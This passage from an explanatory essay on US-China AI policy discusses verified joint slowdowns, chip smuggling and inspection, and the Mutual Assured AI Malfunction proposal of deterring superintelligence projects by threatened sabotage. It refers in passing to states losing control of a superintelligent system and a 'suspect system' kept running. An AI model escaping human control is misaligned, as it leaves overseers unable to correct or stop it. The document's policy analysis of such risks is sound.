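Supporters of a verified joint slowdown, including the AI Futures Project in July 2026, want the United States and China each to slow down and be able to check that the other is doing so. If this worked, the United States could slow down for longer than its lead, which Amodei's plan for American companies doesn't allow. For example, if both countries stopped for six months, a four-month American lead would still be four months.

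To verify a slowdown, inspectors have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Inspectors can find the largest sites fairly easily from satellite images, but smuggled chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At the middle estimate, they would fill about eight data centers the size of Horinger. The United States could not rely on China's promise to stop if it didn't know whether those chips were running. Building location reporting into new chips would help inspectors track future sales, but not the chips already in China.

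China would have its own doubts and would want to inspect American companies' internal models, which even the US government often can't do. It would also be agreeing to stay behind, so it might ask for something in return, such as access to better chips. Giving China those chips would reduce the American lead after the slowdown ended, so an American president who valued the lead highly might refuse.

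A smaller agreement would be easier. The two governments could promise to warn each other about dangerous systems and to pause any training run that used the same methods, without slowing the rest of their industries. They would need to share technical evidence, but they would not need to count every chip. The incident hotline they discussed in September could be a first step.

### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the threat of sabotage

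In a 2025 paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way for the two countries to restrain each other without trusting each other. Like Katzke and Futerman, they argued that a country has reason to stop a rival from finishing a superintelligence project, whether it fears that the rival will control the system or lose control of it.

The rival could begin by spying on the project and quietly damaging its training runs. If that failed, it could launch larger cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and finally bomb them. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side knows the other can ruin its project, so each has a reason not to start a reckless one.

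The threat of sabotage is meant to make a bid for superintelligence worth less than holding back. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to a country, holding back is worth 40, and a sabotaged bid is worth nothing. If s is the chance that the rival sabotages the bid, the bid is worth 100(1 − s), so the country should hold back when s is above 60%. If the country also sees a 30% chance of losing control of the system, and that outcome is worth nothing too, the bid is worth 70(1 − s) and a 43% chance of sabotage is enough to make holding back the better choice.

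To make this deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and his coauthors suggested that governments say clearly which projects would provoke them and how they would respond, and build large data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also wanted countries to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to continue competing in other ways, such as by making more chips at home.

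Critics doubt the threat to attack a rival's AI project is credible. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop such a project, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless work. They add that either might take that risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. The threat also depends on good intelligence. A country that notices a dangerous project late may have to choose between a desperate attack and doing nothing, and one that mistakes an ordinary project for a dangerous one may attack needlessly.

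If the threat of Chinese sabotage is credible, it weakens the claim that a stop would hand China the lead. A president who kept a suspect system running to stay ahead might provoke China into sabotaging it. The United States would then lose the system anyway and risk a war. He would do better to halt the system and show Beijing that he had. But the same threat could encourage secrecy, because a government that fears an attack has a reason to hide its most advanced projects and any signs that they are going wrong.
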